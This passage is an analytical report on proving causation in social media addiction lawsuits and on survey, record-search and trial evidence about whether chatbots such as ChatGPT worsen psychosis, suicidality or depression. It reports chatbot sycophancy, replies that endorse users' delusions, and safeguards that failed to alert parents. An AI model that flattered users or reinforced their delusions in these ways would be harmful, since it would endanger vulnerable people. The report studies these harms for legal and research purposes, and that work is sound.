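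A 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, which means that differences in hours account for about 0.3 percent of the differences in well-being. The researchers considered the correlation too small to matter, while Twenge pointed out that it ran in the same direction as many other results. Both could be right if social media badly harms a minority of teenagers and barely affects the rest. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher, said that researchers who analyze individual users consistently find a sizable group who are susceptible. That finding would support general causation for the group, but a plaintiff would still have to show that she belongs to it.

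### Which experts Kuhl admitted

Kuhl barred one of the eleven experts from testifying about general causation and limited what several others could say. The table covers every expert except Stuart Murray, whose opinions she did not discuss individually.

| Expert | Field | Main basis for the opinions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Goldfield | Health research | Five years of meta-analyses | Admitted, except on what the companies knew or should have known |
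| Kara Bagot | Child psychiatry | Review of published studies | Admitted, except on the companies' intent |
| Drew Cingel | Communication | His own research and literature searches | Admitted, but may not define psychiatric diagnoses |
| Anna Lembke | Addiction psychiatry | Clinical work and addiction research | Admitted |
| Dimitri Christakis | Pediatrics | Meta-analyses and company studies | Admitted |
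| Ramin Mojtabai | Psychiatric epidemiology | Systematic review of studies | Admitted |
| Eva Telzer | Neuroscience | Brain imaging and long-term studies | Admitted |
| Jean Twenge | Psychology | The four kinds of research above | Admitted |
| Arturo Béjar | Online safety engineering | His work at Meta and tests of Instagram | Admitted on excessive use, but not on mental illness |
| Lotte Rubaek | Clinical psychology | Treatment of young people who self-harm | Excluded |

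Two recent decisions by California appeals courts guided her. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may reach a conclusion that no published study has stated. It reasoned that unfinished research should not prevent the first victims of a new hazard from having their cases heard.

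The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), a case about a diabetes drug. The plaintiffs' expert relied on a single clinical trial that found more hospital stays for heart failure, although the trial's investigators had warned that the result might be a false positive. He conceded that it could have been due to chance. He also disregarded studies of patients that found no link and used animal research he was not qualified to analyze. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

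The social media experts were in a much stronger position than the *Onglyza* expert, because they drew on many studies of different kinds and most of the experts discussed contrary results. Kuhl would not exclude an opinion because one of the studies behind it had flaws. This is reasonable, since different studies can correct for each other's weaknesses. But combining studies does not remove a flaw they all share, such as the failure to separate features from content.

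The companies pointed to contradictions in the experts' earlier statements, but Kuhl left any inconsistencies for cross-examination. Telzer had told the New York Times that researchers could not claim from her brain imaging study that social media was changing the brain, and in 2025 she co-wrote a paper that called the research on well-being inconclusive. Kuhl read the newspaper comment as limited to that one study, and Telzer testified that much more evidence had appeared since 2023. Kuhl also criticized the companies for misrepresenting the experts' testimony several times, once by attributing to Telzer a sentence that was not in the video they cited.

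The companies also objected that "social media addiction" does not appear in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Kuhl held that this was not enough to exclude an expert who believes the condition exists. Lembke, for example, applied the signs doctors use for drug addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. When a lawyer asked about a runner who became irritable after missing a run, she said that irritability alone would not make him an addict. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases can cite this ruling if a company objects that "AI psychosis" is not an official diagnosis.

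The companies also objected that the experts had combined several disorders in one Bradford Hill analysis. They relied on Judge Cote's criticism of the same approach in the acetaminophen litigation, but an appeals court later rejected that criticism. Kuhl declined to follow Cote, noting that the plaintiffs in her case claimed a wide range of mental and emotional harm.

Kuhl also let the experts treat the platforms as a group. Christakis compared them to brands of cigarettes, which cause the same diseases in the same way despite small differences. YouTube and Snap said their services were different, but they had given Kuhl no evidence of which features each platform had and when. A company that submits a detailed history of its product might do better with this argument.

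Kuhl repeatedly wrote that the companies had "failed to show" a flaw in an expert's method, which suggests that she made them prove the experts unreliable. In federal court, the amended Rule 702 would require the plaintiffs to show that each opinion is more likely than not reliable. A federal judge could therefore admit fewer of these opinions from the same reports, especially those about particular features, without disagreeing with Kuhl about the science.

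Rubaek's exclusion is the part of the ruling most relevant to chatbot plaintiffs. She leads a group in Denmark that treats and researches self-harm, and she had served on Meta's own panel of advisers on suicide and self-injury. But she had not systematically reviewed the research on social media or studied its overall effect on young people herself. Kuhl held that diagnosing patients and identifying what contributed to their injuries requires different expertise from showing that notifications can cause self-harm in general. A psychiatrist who has treated a dozen delusional chatbot users would face the same objection, and *Garner* would not make an opinion admissible if it lacked a reliable method.

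### Whether users could prove causation themselves

If Kuhl had excluded every expert on general causation, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that their own testimony was enough to prove it. A plaintiff can tell a jury how she felt, how long she scrolled and what happened when she tried to stop. It is less clear whether she may also testify that the scrolling caused her depression, and whether jurors could rely on that testimony alone.

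California law gives plaintiffs some support. Kuhl cited a 2020 appeals decision, *Shirvanyan v. Los Angeles Community College District*, for the rule that jurors may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. That rule makes most sense for distress that jurors know from their own lives, such as misery after losing a job, but few jurors know from experience whether an endless feed can produce an eating disorder. Kuhl admitted most of the experts, so she did not have to decide how far the rule extends. In the first case to reach trial, she relied on both the plaintiff's testimony and an expert's opinion.

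### K.G.M.'s case before trial

The plaintiff in that case, a young woman called K.G.M. in court papers, said that social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each asked for summary judgment. Kuhl denied all four motions in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), issued on November 5.

K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. In a report on general causation, Bagot said that such features could cause this kind of harm. Kuhl held that this evidence was enough for a jury to decide whether the features had been a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm, even if harmful posts had also played a part.

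Kuhl required little evidence of specific causation at this stage, as her reasoning about Snap shows. She held that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M., because K.G.M. had used the app and Bagot had said that its features could cause the types of harm K.G.M. suffered. A judge in a chemical case would usually require more than proof of exposure and general causation. Many teenagers who do not use Snapchat are depressed, and Snap argued that the records documented many other causes of K.G.M.'s injuries. Kuhl's order cites no expert who had ruled out those causes.

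ByteDance argued that K.G.M. already had mental health problems when she started using TikTok. Kuhl replied that TikTok could have contributed to those problems or made them worse, and that a jury would have to decide whether it had. This aggravation theory would also help chatbot users with a history of mental illness, because a company would need to show more than that the illness came first.

In response to the failure-to-warn claim, the companies argued that a warning would have changed nothing, since neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read TikTok's terms of service. The plaintiffs' expert on warnings answered that an effective warning would be large and prominently placed. K.G.M.'s mother learned of the dangers from "60 Minutes," long after her daughter began using the apps. She testified that if she had known earlier, she would never have given her daughter a phone. She described the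 but-for effect of a warning unusually clearly, though with hindsight.

Meta had also asked for rulings on 20 separate injuries, features and warnings. California judges may grant summary judgment on a whole claim but not on part of one, so Kuhl could not remove a feature for weak evidence and leave the others. OpenAI would face the same obstacle in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. For example, if there were enough evidence that sycophancy had harmed a user, the company could not use this procedure to remove the chatbot's memory feature from the same design claim.

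### The 2026 verdict

Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). K.G.M., by then 20, told the jury that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and had been on social media "all day long" as a child. The trial lasted about a month. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors then deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found against both remaining companies on March 25.

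Kuhl had planned to instruct the jury to distinguish design from content. Jurors could hold a company liable for negligently designing or operating its platform, but they could not award damages for harm caused by its decision to publish other people's posts. She admitted that separating the two might not be easy.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven questions, two of them about causation. Jurors found that YouTube's negligence in design or operation and its failure to warn were each a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. They also found that YouTube had been negligent, that it knew or should have known of a danger to minors that users would not recognize, and that a reasonable company would have warned them. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, according to Good Morning America. That was enough because California does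 not require unanimity in civil cases.

The jury put 70 percent of the responsibility on Meta and 30 percent on YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). If the companies divide the compensation in the same proportions, Meta will pay a total of $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. The percentages divide responsibility only between the two companies, so they do not measure how much of K.G.M.'s depression the jurors attributed to social media and how much to the rest of her life.

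The verdict gives limited information about causation. In the Paxil case *Tobin*, jurors made separate findings on general and specific causation. K.G.M.'s jurors decided only whether each company's negligence had harmed her. They must have believed that social media can cause such harm, but they made no finding about how often it does or in whom. The form for YouTube also had no place to record which feature had harmed her, or whether it had caused a new illness or worsened an old one. Jurors could have agreed on the result while disagreeing about these questions.

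### Appeals and later settlements

In June, a Los Angeles judge rejected Meta's and YouTube's requests to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and its report on YouTube's appeal. If the appeals court takes up causation, it could decide whether a plaintiff's testimony and a general opinion about a product's features are enough to prove harm to one person. Such a ruling, unlike Kuhl's decisions, would bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases. The court could instead decide the appeal entirely on Section 230 or the First Amendment, without ruling on causation.

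In August, a lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked the court to combine their trials. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a lawyer for Meta called them "fundamentally different cases." The plaintiffs could use the same experts to show general causation, but the evidence for specific causation would differ because it concerns each plaintiff's family, illnesses and use of the apps. Jurors who heard both histories might use one plaintiff's evidence to fill gaps in the other's.

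The second trial did not get past jury selection. Meta settled on October 30, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Three days later Snap settled with two teenage plaintiffs, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reported that TikTok and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also resolved their parts of the case. K.G.M.'s trial is therefore the only one of the first two Los Angeles bellwether trials to reach a verdict. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are not evidence that their products caused the teenagers' harm.

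### Whether to decide general causation first

A judge with thousands of similar cases can consider general causation first. If no expert can show that the product can cause the harm, the judge can end every case without examining any plaintiff's medical history. The acetaminophen litigation followed this plan, and one ruling on experts ended hundreds of cases before an appeals court reversed much of that ruling.

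Kuhl also ruled on the general causation experts before addressing K.G.M.'s specific claims, but by then the plaintiffs had gathered a great deal of evidence from the companies, and nearly all the experts she admitted had used it. The companies objected that internal documents are not peer-reviewed science. Kuhl answered that an expert on a drug's side effects would naturally consult the manufacturer's records, and that an expert on social media may do the same. If she had required a decision on general causation before this discovery, the experts would have had only published research.

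An early decision on general causation would hurt chatbot plaintiffs even more, because there is less research on chatbots than on social media, and the companies hold the chat logs, safety tests and usage data that could fill the gap. OpenAI could fairly respond that it should not have to pay for full discovery in many cases if nobody can show that ChatGPT causes psychosis. A judge could address both concerns by first ordering the company to produce its safety research and data on users in distress, then ruling on general causation before the parties question dozens of witnesses about individual plaintiffs.

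If a judge asks only whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, a ruling for the company could also end the claims of people who say a chatbot worsened an existing illness. K.G.M.'s case went to trial partly because Kuhl treated worsening as a harm the jury could consider.

### How far the decisions apply to chatbots

Judge Schulman, who oversees the ChatGPT cases, does not have to follow Kuhl, but he does have to follow *Garner* and *Onglyza*. The *Garner* court was sympathetic to the first victims of a new hazard, which helps people suing over a product that has been on the market for only a few years. *Onglyza* makes it risky for an expert to base an opinion on one striking study. The social media experts could cite more than a decade of surveys, experiments and meta-analyses. An expert on chatbots who has only a handful of studies and some case reports will have a harder time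 showing consistent results.

The main question in the social media cases was whether the harm came from the product or from what other people posted on it. That question matters much less for chatbots, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own replies. A company cannot easily attribute a reply that endorses a delusion to another user, so Section 230 is a weaker defense. Plaintiffs can therefore blame both the replies and the features that kept someone reading them, and their experts do not have to separate the effects of the two. Some outside content is still involved, because a chatbot may summarize web pages and its replies depend on what the user has written.

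The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects their choices about how to present posts. Kuhl answered that features such as endless scroll affect users regardless of what they are viewing, so the claims did not target anyone's message. Chatbot plaintiffs can give the same answer about constant availability or reminders to return. That answer is harder to give about a reply that told a man his family was plotting against him, because the alleged harm comes from the reply's meaning. To use Kuhl's reasoning, plaintiffs would have to trace the reply to a general design feature, such as sycophancy, and show that the feature was a substantial factor in the harm.

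Users' testimony will also be less useful in many chatbot cases. K.G.M. could tell jurors how autoplay affected her. When a user has died by suicide, jurors cannot hear from him, and the chat log may not show why he acted. A survivor of psychosis can testify, but the illness may have distorted his understanding of what was happening. Jurors' own experience will also help them less with a claim that conversation produced a fixed delusion than with a claim of ordinary sadness. The plaintiffs in those cases will probably need experts on both general and specific causation, even if an appeals court approves the lighter proof that Kuhl accepted from K.G.M.

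## Surveys, health records and company counts of chatbot users

The most direct evidence of general causation would be a study showing that heavy chatbot users become psychotic or die by suicide more often than comparable people. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots and asked thousands of adults about their AI use and mood. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis each week. An expert witness could cite any of this work, but none of it gives a relative risk for suicide or psychosis.

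### Searches of psychiatric records

Aarhus University's press release *New research* reports that Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found cases in which a chatbot seemed to have made a patient worse, mainly by worsening delusions. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The notes of 126 patients contained at least one of them. Two of the researchers read those notes independently, then agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for eleven of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five.

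The 126 patients were about 0.2 percent of those in the records. Far more patients had probably used a chatbot, so doctors must seldom have asked about it or recorded it. Østergaard called the cases the tip of the iceberg, according to Healthcare in Europe, but stressed that a causal link is hard to prove. He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded. But some of the 38 patients might have got worse even without a chatbot, so 38 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of patients harmed by chatbots.

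*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers looked only for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and found 73. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

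| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| What counted as a case | Any psychiatric problem to which a chatbot may have contributed | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%), including 11 with delusions (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Doctors may also take a fuller history at a first episode, and so learn about chatbot use more often.

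Patients may already have been mentally ill before their first psychotic episode. Of the 28 patients, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters thought that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. They thought it had worsened existing or emerging symptoms in 18 and had become the subject of the delusion in six. These ratings support the claim that chatbots aggravate symptoms more than the claim that they make healthy people psychotic. They are weak evidence for either claim, because the raters relied on clinicians' notes instead of chat logs and used categories that nobody had validated clinically.

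Of the study's 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits, which concern that model, may point to this timing. But more than half of the study period also came after the release, and over the same months more people began using chatbots and doctors began hearing about "AI psychosis" in the news. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

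To calculate a relative risk, researchers need four counts: users who fell ill, users who stayed well, nonusers who fell ill and nonusers who stayed well. The record searches give only a rough idea of the first count. A hospital would have some notes about patients who relapsed during heavy chatbot use even if chatbot users and nonusers relapsed equally often.

### The national survey of AI use and depression

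Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, compared users with nonusers, but they measured depression, not suicide or psychosis. In April and May 2025, they asked 20,847 American adults how often they used AI and gave them a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27. About 10 percent used AI at least daily. Of these, 32 percent scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 26 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and other social characteristics, daily users had 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression (confidence interval 15 to 46 percent).

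An odds ratio overstates the relative risk when a condition is common, as depression was in this survey. The relative risk here is about 1.2. Even if AI use caused the entire difference, the probability of causation would be about 17 percent, far below what the doubling rule requires.

More frequent AI use was associated with modestly more depressive symptoms, but scores did not keep rising beyond once-a-day use. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. An expert who cited the survey as evidence of a dose effect would still have to explain why the heaviest users did not score highest.

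Plaintiffs could make better use of the finding that personal use was associated with depression but use for work or school was not. One would expect this if intimate conversations did the harm, but also if unhappy people used AI for company. The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64. In that group, daily users had 54 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The association was not significant among those aged 18 to 24. The survey did not include minors, so it offers little help in suits over harm to teenagers.

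Differences between kinds of AI use are hard to interpret. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms than others, but the association was somewhat larger for programming and writing. Help with programming seems unlikely to make students depressed. A more likely explanation is that students under pressure use AI for certain tasks, and the same could be true of those who use it for companionship.

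### Distress as a reason for using chatbots

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect is the cause. A depressed person may talk to a chatbot at night because he cannot sleep and does not want to wake anyone. A survey that measures chatbot use and mood at the same time cannot distinguish him from someone whose mood sank after months of conversation. Perlis and colleagues say their results are as consistent with depression leading to AI use as with the reverse.

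People in distress seek out chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, cites estimates that roughly 25 to 50 percent of people surveyed in Germany, Britain and the United States use chatbots for their mental health, though some of those surveys covered only chatbot users. In a separate survey of young adults, people at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but they had about 1.7 to 2.6 times the odds of using one heavily, such as for more than half an hour a day. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would therefore show more psychosis among the heavy users even if the chatbot's replies were harmless.

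*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes repeated associations between problematic or companionship-oriented chatbot use and loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. The review concludes that the findings fit the idea that people use chatbots to make up for something missing in their lives, but do not show whether the distress came before the chatbot use.

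*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times over a short period, which helps show what came first. Students who felt more supported by a chatbot later reported more anxiety about socializing, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. But feeling supported at the second survey also predicted less loneliness at the third. A more demanding statistical model was meant to separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students, but the researchers could not get it to work. The link between chatbot support and anxiety may therefore exist only because shy students valued chatbots more from the start.

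Evidence that distress came first would not rule out harm from the chatbot. A delusional man may turn to ChatGPT because he is already ill, and its agreement may then make him worse. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose a loop in which a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen the beliefs. They say nobody has yet established the causal claim. If the loop exists, reverse causation and aggravation occur in the same person, and surveying each person only once cannot separate them.

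Confounding is another difficulty, because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Perlis and colleagues found that adjusting for social media use made no difference, which counts against the idea that they had merely picked out people who spend too much time online. But they could not rule out an effect of earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which a defendant would raise first.

### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

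OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Au Yeung and colleagues multiplied the first two percentages by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025, which gives about 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. They caution that nobody outside the company has validated the percentages.

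OpenAI appears not to have updated its 2025 percentages for all users. In September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 rates, 1.8 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The true numbers could be quite different, because both the model and the way OpenAI measures distress have changed. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

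The estimates also include false alarms. OpenAI says it accepts some to avoid missing too many people in real danger, and it compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag one who is sick and about 100 who are healthy. The announcement gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flagged users were in crisis.

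Even accurate counts would not show whether ChatGPT had caused anything. Many suicidal people call suicide hotlines, but that doesn't mean the hotlines made them suicidal. Interpreting the 0.15 percent would require knowing what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT think about suicide in a given week, measured in the same way. That is difficult to measure because nonusers leave no chat logs to search. Without that comparison, a company also cannot use the small percentages to prove that its chatbot is safe. The counts are better evidence of what OpenAI knew about its users by October 2025, which matters for the failure-to-warn claims.

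Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's, but the agreement means little because the two figures measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, described a chatbot worsening their psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the cause.

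### The deaths that would occur anyway

A product with more than a billion users will have many users who die by suicide even if it has no effect on them. The world suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, the expected number of suicides among them would be

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000 a year,

or about 2,100 a week. At the older international rate of 13 per 100,000, it would be 156,000 a year. Both figures are rough, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country.

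Most of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some would have told it about their despair. Lawyers and journalists could therefore find many suicides that followed a conversation with ChatGPT even if its replies had never affected whether someone died. A list of such deaths, however long, cannot by itself establish general causation.

The calculation assumes that chatbots have no effect, so it cannot show that they are harmless. Nobody has published a count of actual suicides among ChatGPT's users. The true number could be above or below 108,000, and even an accurate total might not reveal a serious danger to a few people. The table compares four hypothetical situations.

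| Hypothetical effect of the chatbot | Suicides among users in a year | Deaths the chatbot caused | Relative risk for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Raises every user's risk by 5 percent | 113,400 | 5,400 | 1.05 |
| Triples the risk for 1 user in 1,000 | 110,400 | 2,400 | 1.02 |
| Prevents 5,000 deaths and causes 3,000 | 106,000 | 3,000 | 0.98 |

The plaintiffs' theory most resembles the third situation. It assumes that 1.2 million users receive dangerous replies and were already at high risk, with 100 suicides per 100,000 people a year. The replies raise the number of suicides in this group from 1,200 to 3,600 a year. The probability of causation for a death in the group is 67 percent, but the relative risk for all users is only 1.02. National statistics would not reveal the effect either. About 740,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or 9 per 100,000,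 and 2,400 more deaths would raise that total by a third of 1 percent.

### Harm that chatbots may prevent

In the table's last situation, the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes, and a study of all users would find it slightly protective. It would still have caused 3,000 deaths, just as a drug that cures most patients can still kill a few. The lives saved may matter elsewhere in a lawsuit, such as when a jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks.

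Some observational evidence points to benefits. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, researchers in Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. Among the companionship users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The Danish record search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to learn about their illness or to feel less alone, compared with 38 whose notes suggested harm.

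These findings have the same weaknesses as the evidence of harm. The Guangzhou researchers asked about AI use and loneliness at the same time, so their result could reflect sociable people being more willing to try a new kind of companion. The Danish notes cannot show how the 32 patients would have fared without a chatbot. A company cannot consistently dismiss the depression survey because it found only a correlation and then rely on the loneliness survey.

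Randomized trials provide better evidence of benefit, but mostly for chatbots built to deliver a particular therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on benefits and harms, rates the evidence of short-term symptom relief in those trials as stronger than the evidence on companion chatbots. It regards dependency as a documented harm in some groups, though nobody has measured how much of it chatbots cause in the population. A few weeks of symptom relief from a therapy program is weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects a delusional user over several months.

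### A study that could answer the question

Suicide is too rare to study well by following a large group of chatbot users over time. Among a million users, about 90 would die by suicide in a year. If 1 in 1,000 users received dangerous replies, that would be 1,000 people, and even at a high-risk rate of 100 per 100,000, only one of them would be expected to die by suicide that year. The difference between one death and three could easily be chance.

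A case-control study avoids this problem by starting with the people who were harmed. Researchers would identify, say, 500 users who had died by suicide and match each with four living users of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who used the chatbot about as much. Raters who did not know which users had died would then read everyone's logs from the preceding months and record whether the chatbot had endorsed hopelessness or a delusion. If it had done so for 20 of the 500 who died and 40 of the 2,000 others, the odds ratio would be about 2. The same design would work for first admissions with psychosis.

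The raters would have to look at whole conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on testing chatbots for safety, argues that users drift toward delusion or crisis over days or weeks and that risk rarely appears at a single moment. Counting hours of use or rating only the last reply would miss this drift. The raters would also have to record when the user first showed signs of illness, since later replies could worsen the illness but could not have started it.

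Matching would not remove every difference, because people who are becoming ill write different messages and so receive different replies. Researchers could address this by comparing users who wrote similar messages to different versions of the chatbot. OpenAI says that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. If such replies cause harm, users who expressed delusions after the update should have needed hospital care less often than those who expressed similar delusions before it. The comparison would also fit the design defect claims, which depend on what a safer ChatGPT would have done. One limitation is that OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks around the same time.

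Only the companies have much of the data for such a study. Researchers would need

- the complete logs, including the dates and the version of the model that wrote each reply;
- the warnings that the company's safety systems produced, and how often those systems were wrong;
- enough identifying information to link accounts to hospital and death records.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that the company already tracks how people's use of its individual plans changes over time. However, it publishes only aggregates, which nobody can link to a hospital admission. Some users would also be hard to include in linked data. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that outsiders do not know how well OpenAI identifies teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, or how often its alerts to parents fail.

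Linking millions of private conversations to medical records would also seriously invade users' privacy. An independent institution could do the linking, so the company would not see the medical records and the hospitals would not see the chats. Lawyers can obtain their own clients' logs in discovery, but a judge would probably hesitate to give them the logs of thousands of strangers for comparison.

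Public health researchers have begun to ask for long-term monitoring. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the World Health Organization published the conclusions of an expert workshop in March 2026, and the workshop recommended tracking outcomes such as emotional dependence. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators log psychiatric harm from chatbots as they log the side effects of drugs. Such a register could reveal new patterns of harm sooner than a case-control study, but it would have no comparison group unless someone also collected data on users who stayed well.

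## Experiments on users and tests of chatbot behavior

Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can avoid the reverse causation and confounding that weaken the surveys. Several trials have done this since 2025 and measured people's moods, beliefs and attachment to the chatbot. Other researchers test the chatbot itself by sending it messages from an imaginary user who is losing touch with reality, then scoring its replies.

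### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes.

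Plaintiffs are more likely to cite the finding that people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the assigned groups, so an expert would be wrong to present this finding as randomized proof of a dose effect.

The trial doesn't help the defense much either, because every group talked to a chatbot. The researchers compared ways of using one and did not test whether people would have been better off without one.

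### A trial that varied the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the design of a drug trial. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

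People who used the warmer versions became more attached. On a 100-point scale, their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher than among people who used the colder versions. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, so an expert could not claim that more warmth always brings more attachment. Repeated use of the warmer versions also raised belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points, which is relevant because some people with chatbot-related delusions believe that the chatbot is sentient.

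The researchers also looked for a pattern resembling dependency, in which a person wants the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, they estimated one extra case for every 11, with an odds ratio of 1.70. The last two figures imply rates of about 27 and 18 percent, a relative risk of 1.5 and a probability of causation of about 34 percent. This relative risk comes from random assignment, unlike those from surveys, but the outcome is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not an illness.

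Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The margin of error rules out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, though a small group could still have fared much worse. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to politics. The emotional-topics group did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so the political conversations may have helped a little, but the researchers did not randomize this comparison.

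### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Sycophancy is one of the defects alleged in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, and researchers can vary it while keeping the rest of a chatbot the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. On 7-point scales, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When another 804 people read a hypothetical dispute and a single reply, the differences were larger, at 2.04 points for being in the right and 1.45 for willingness to repair the relationship.

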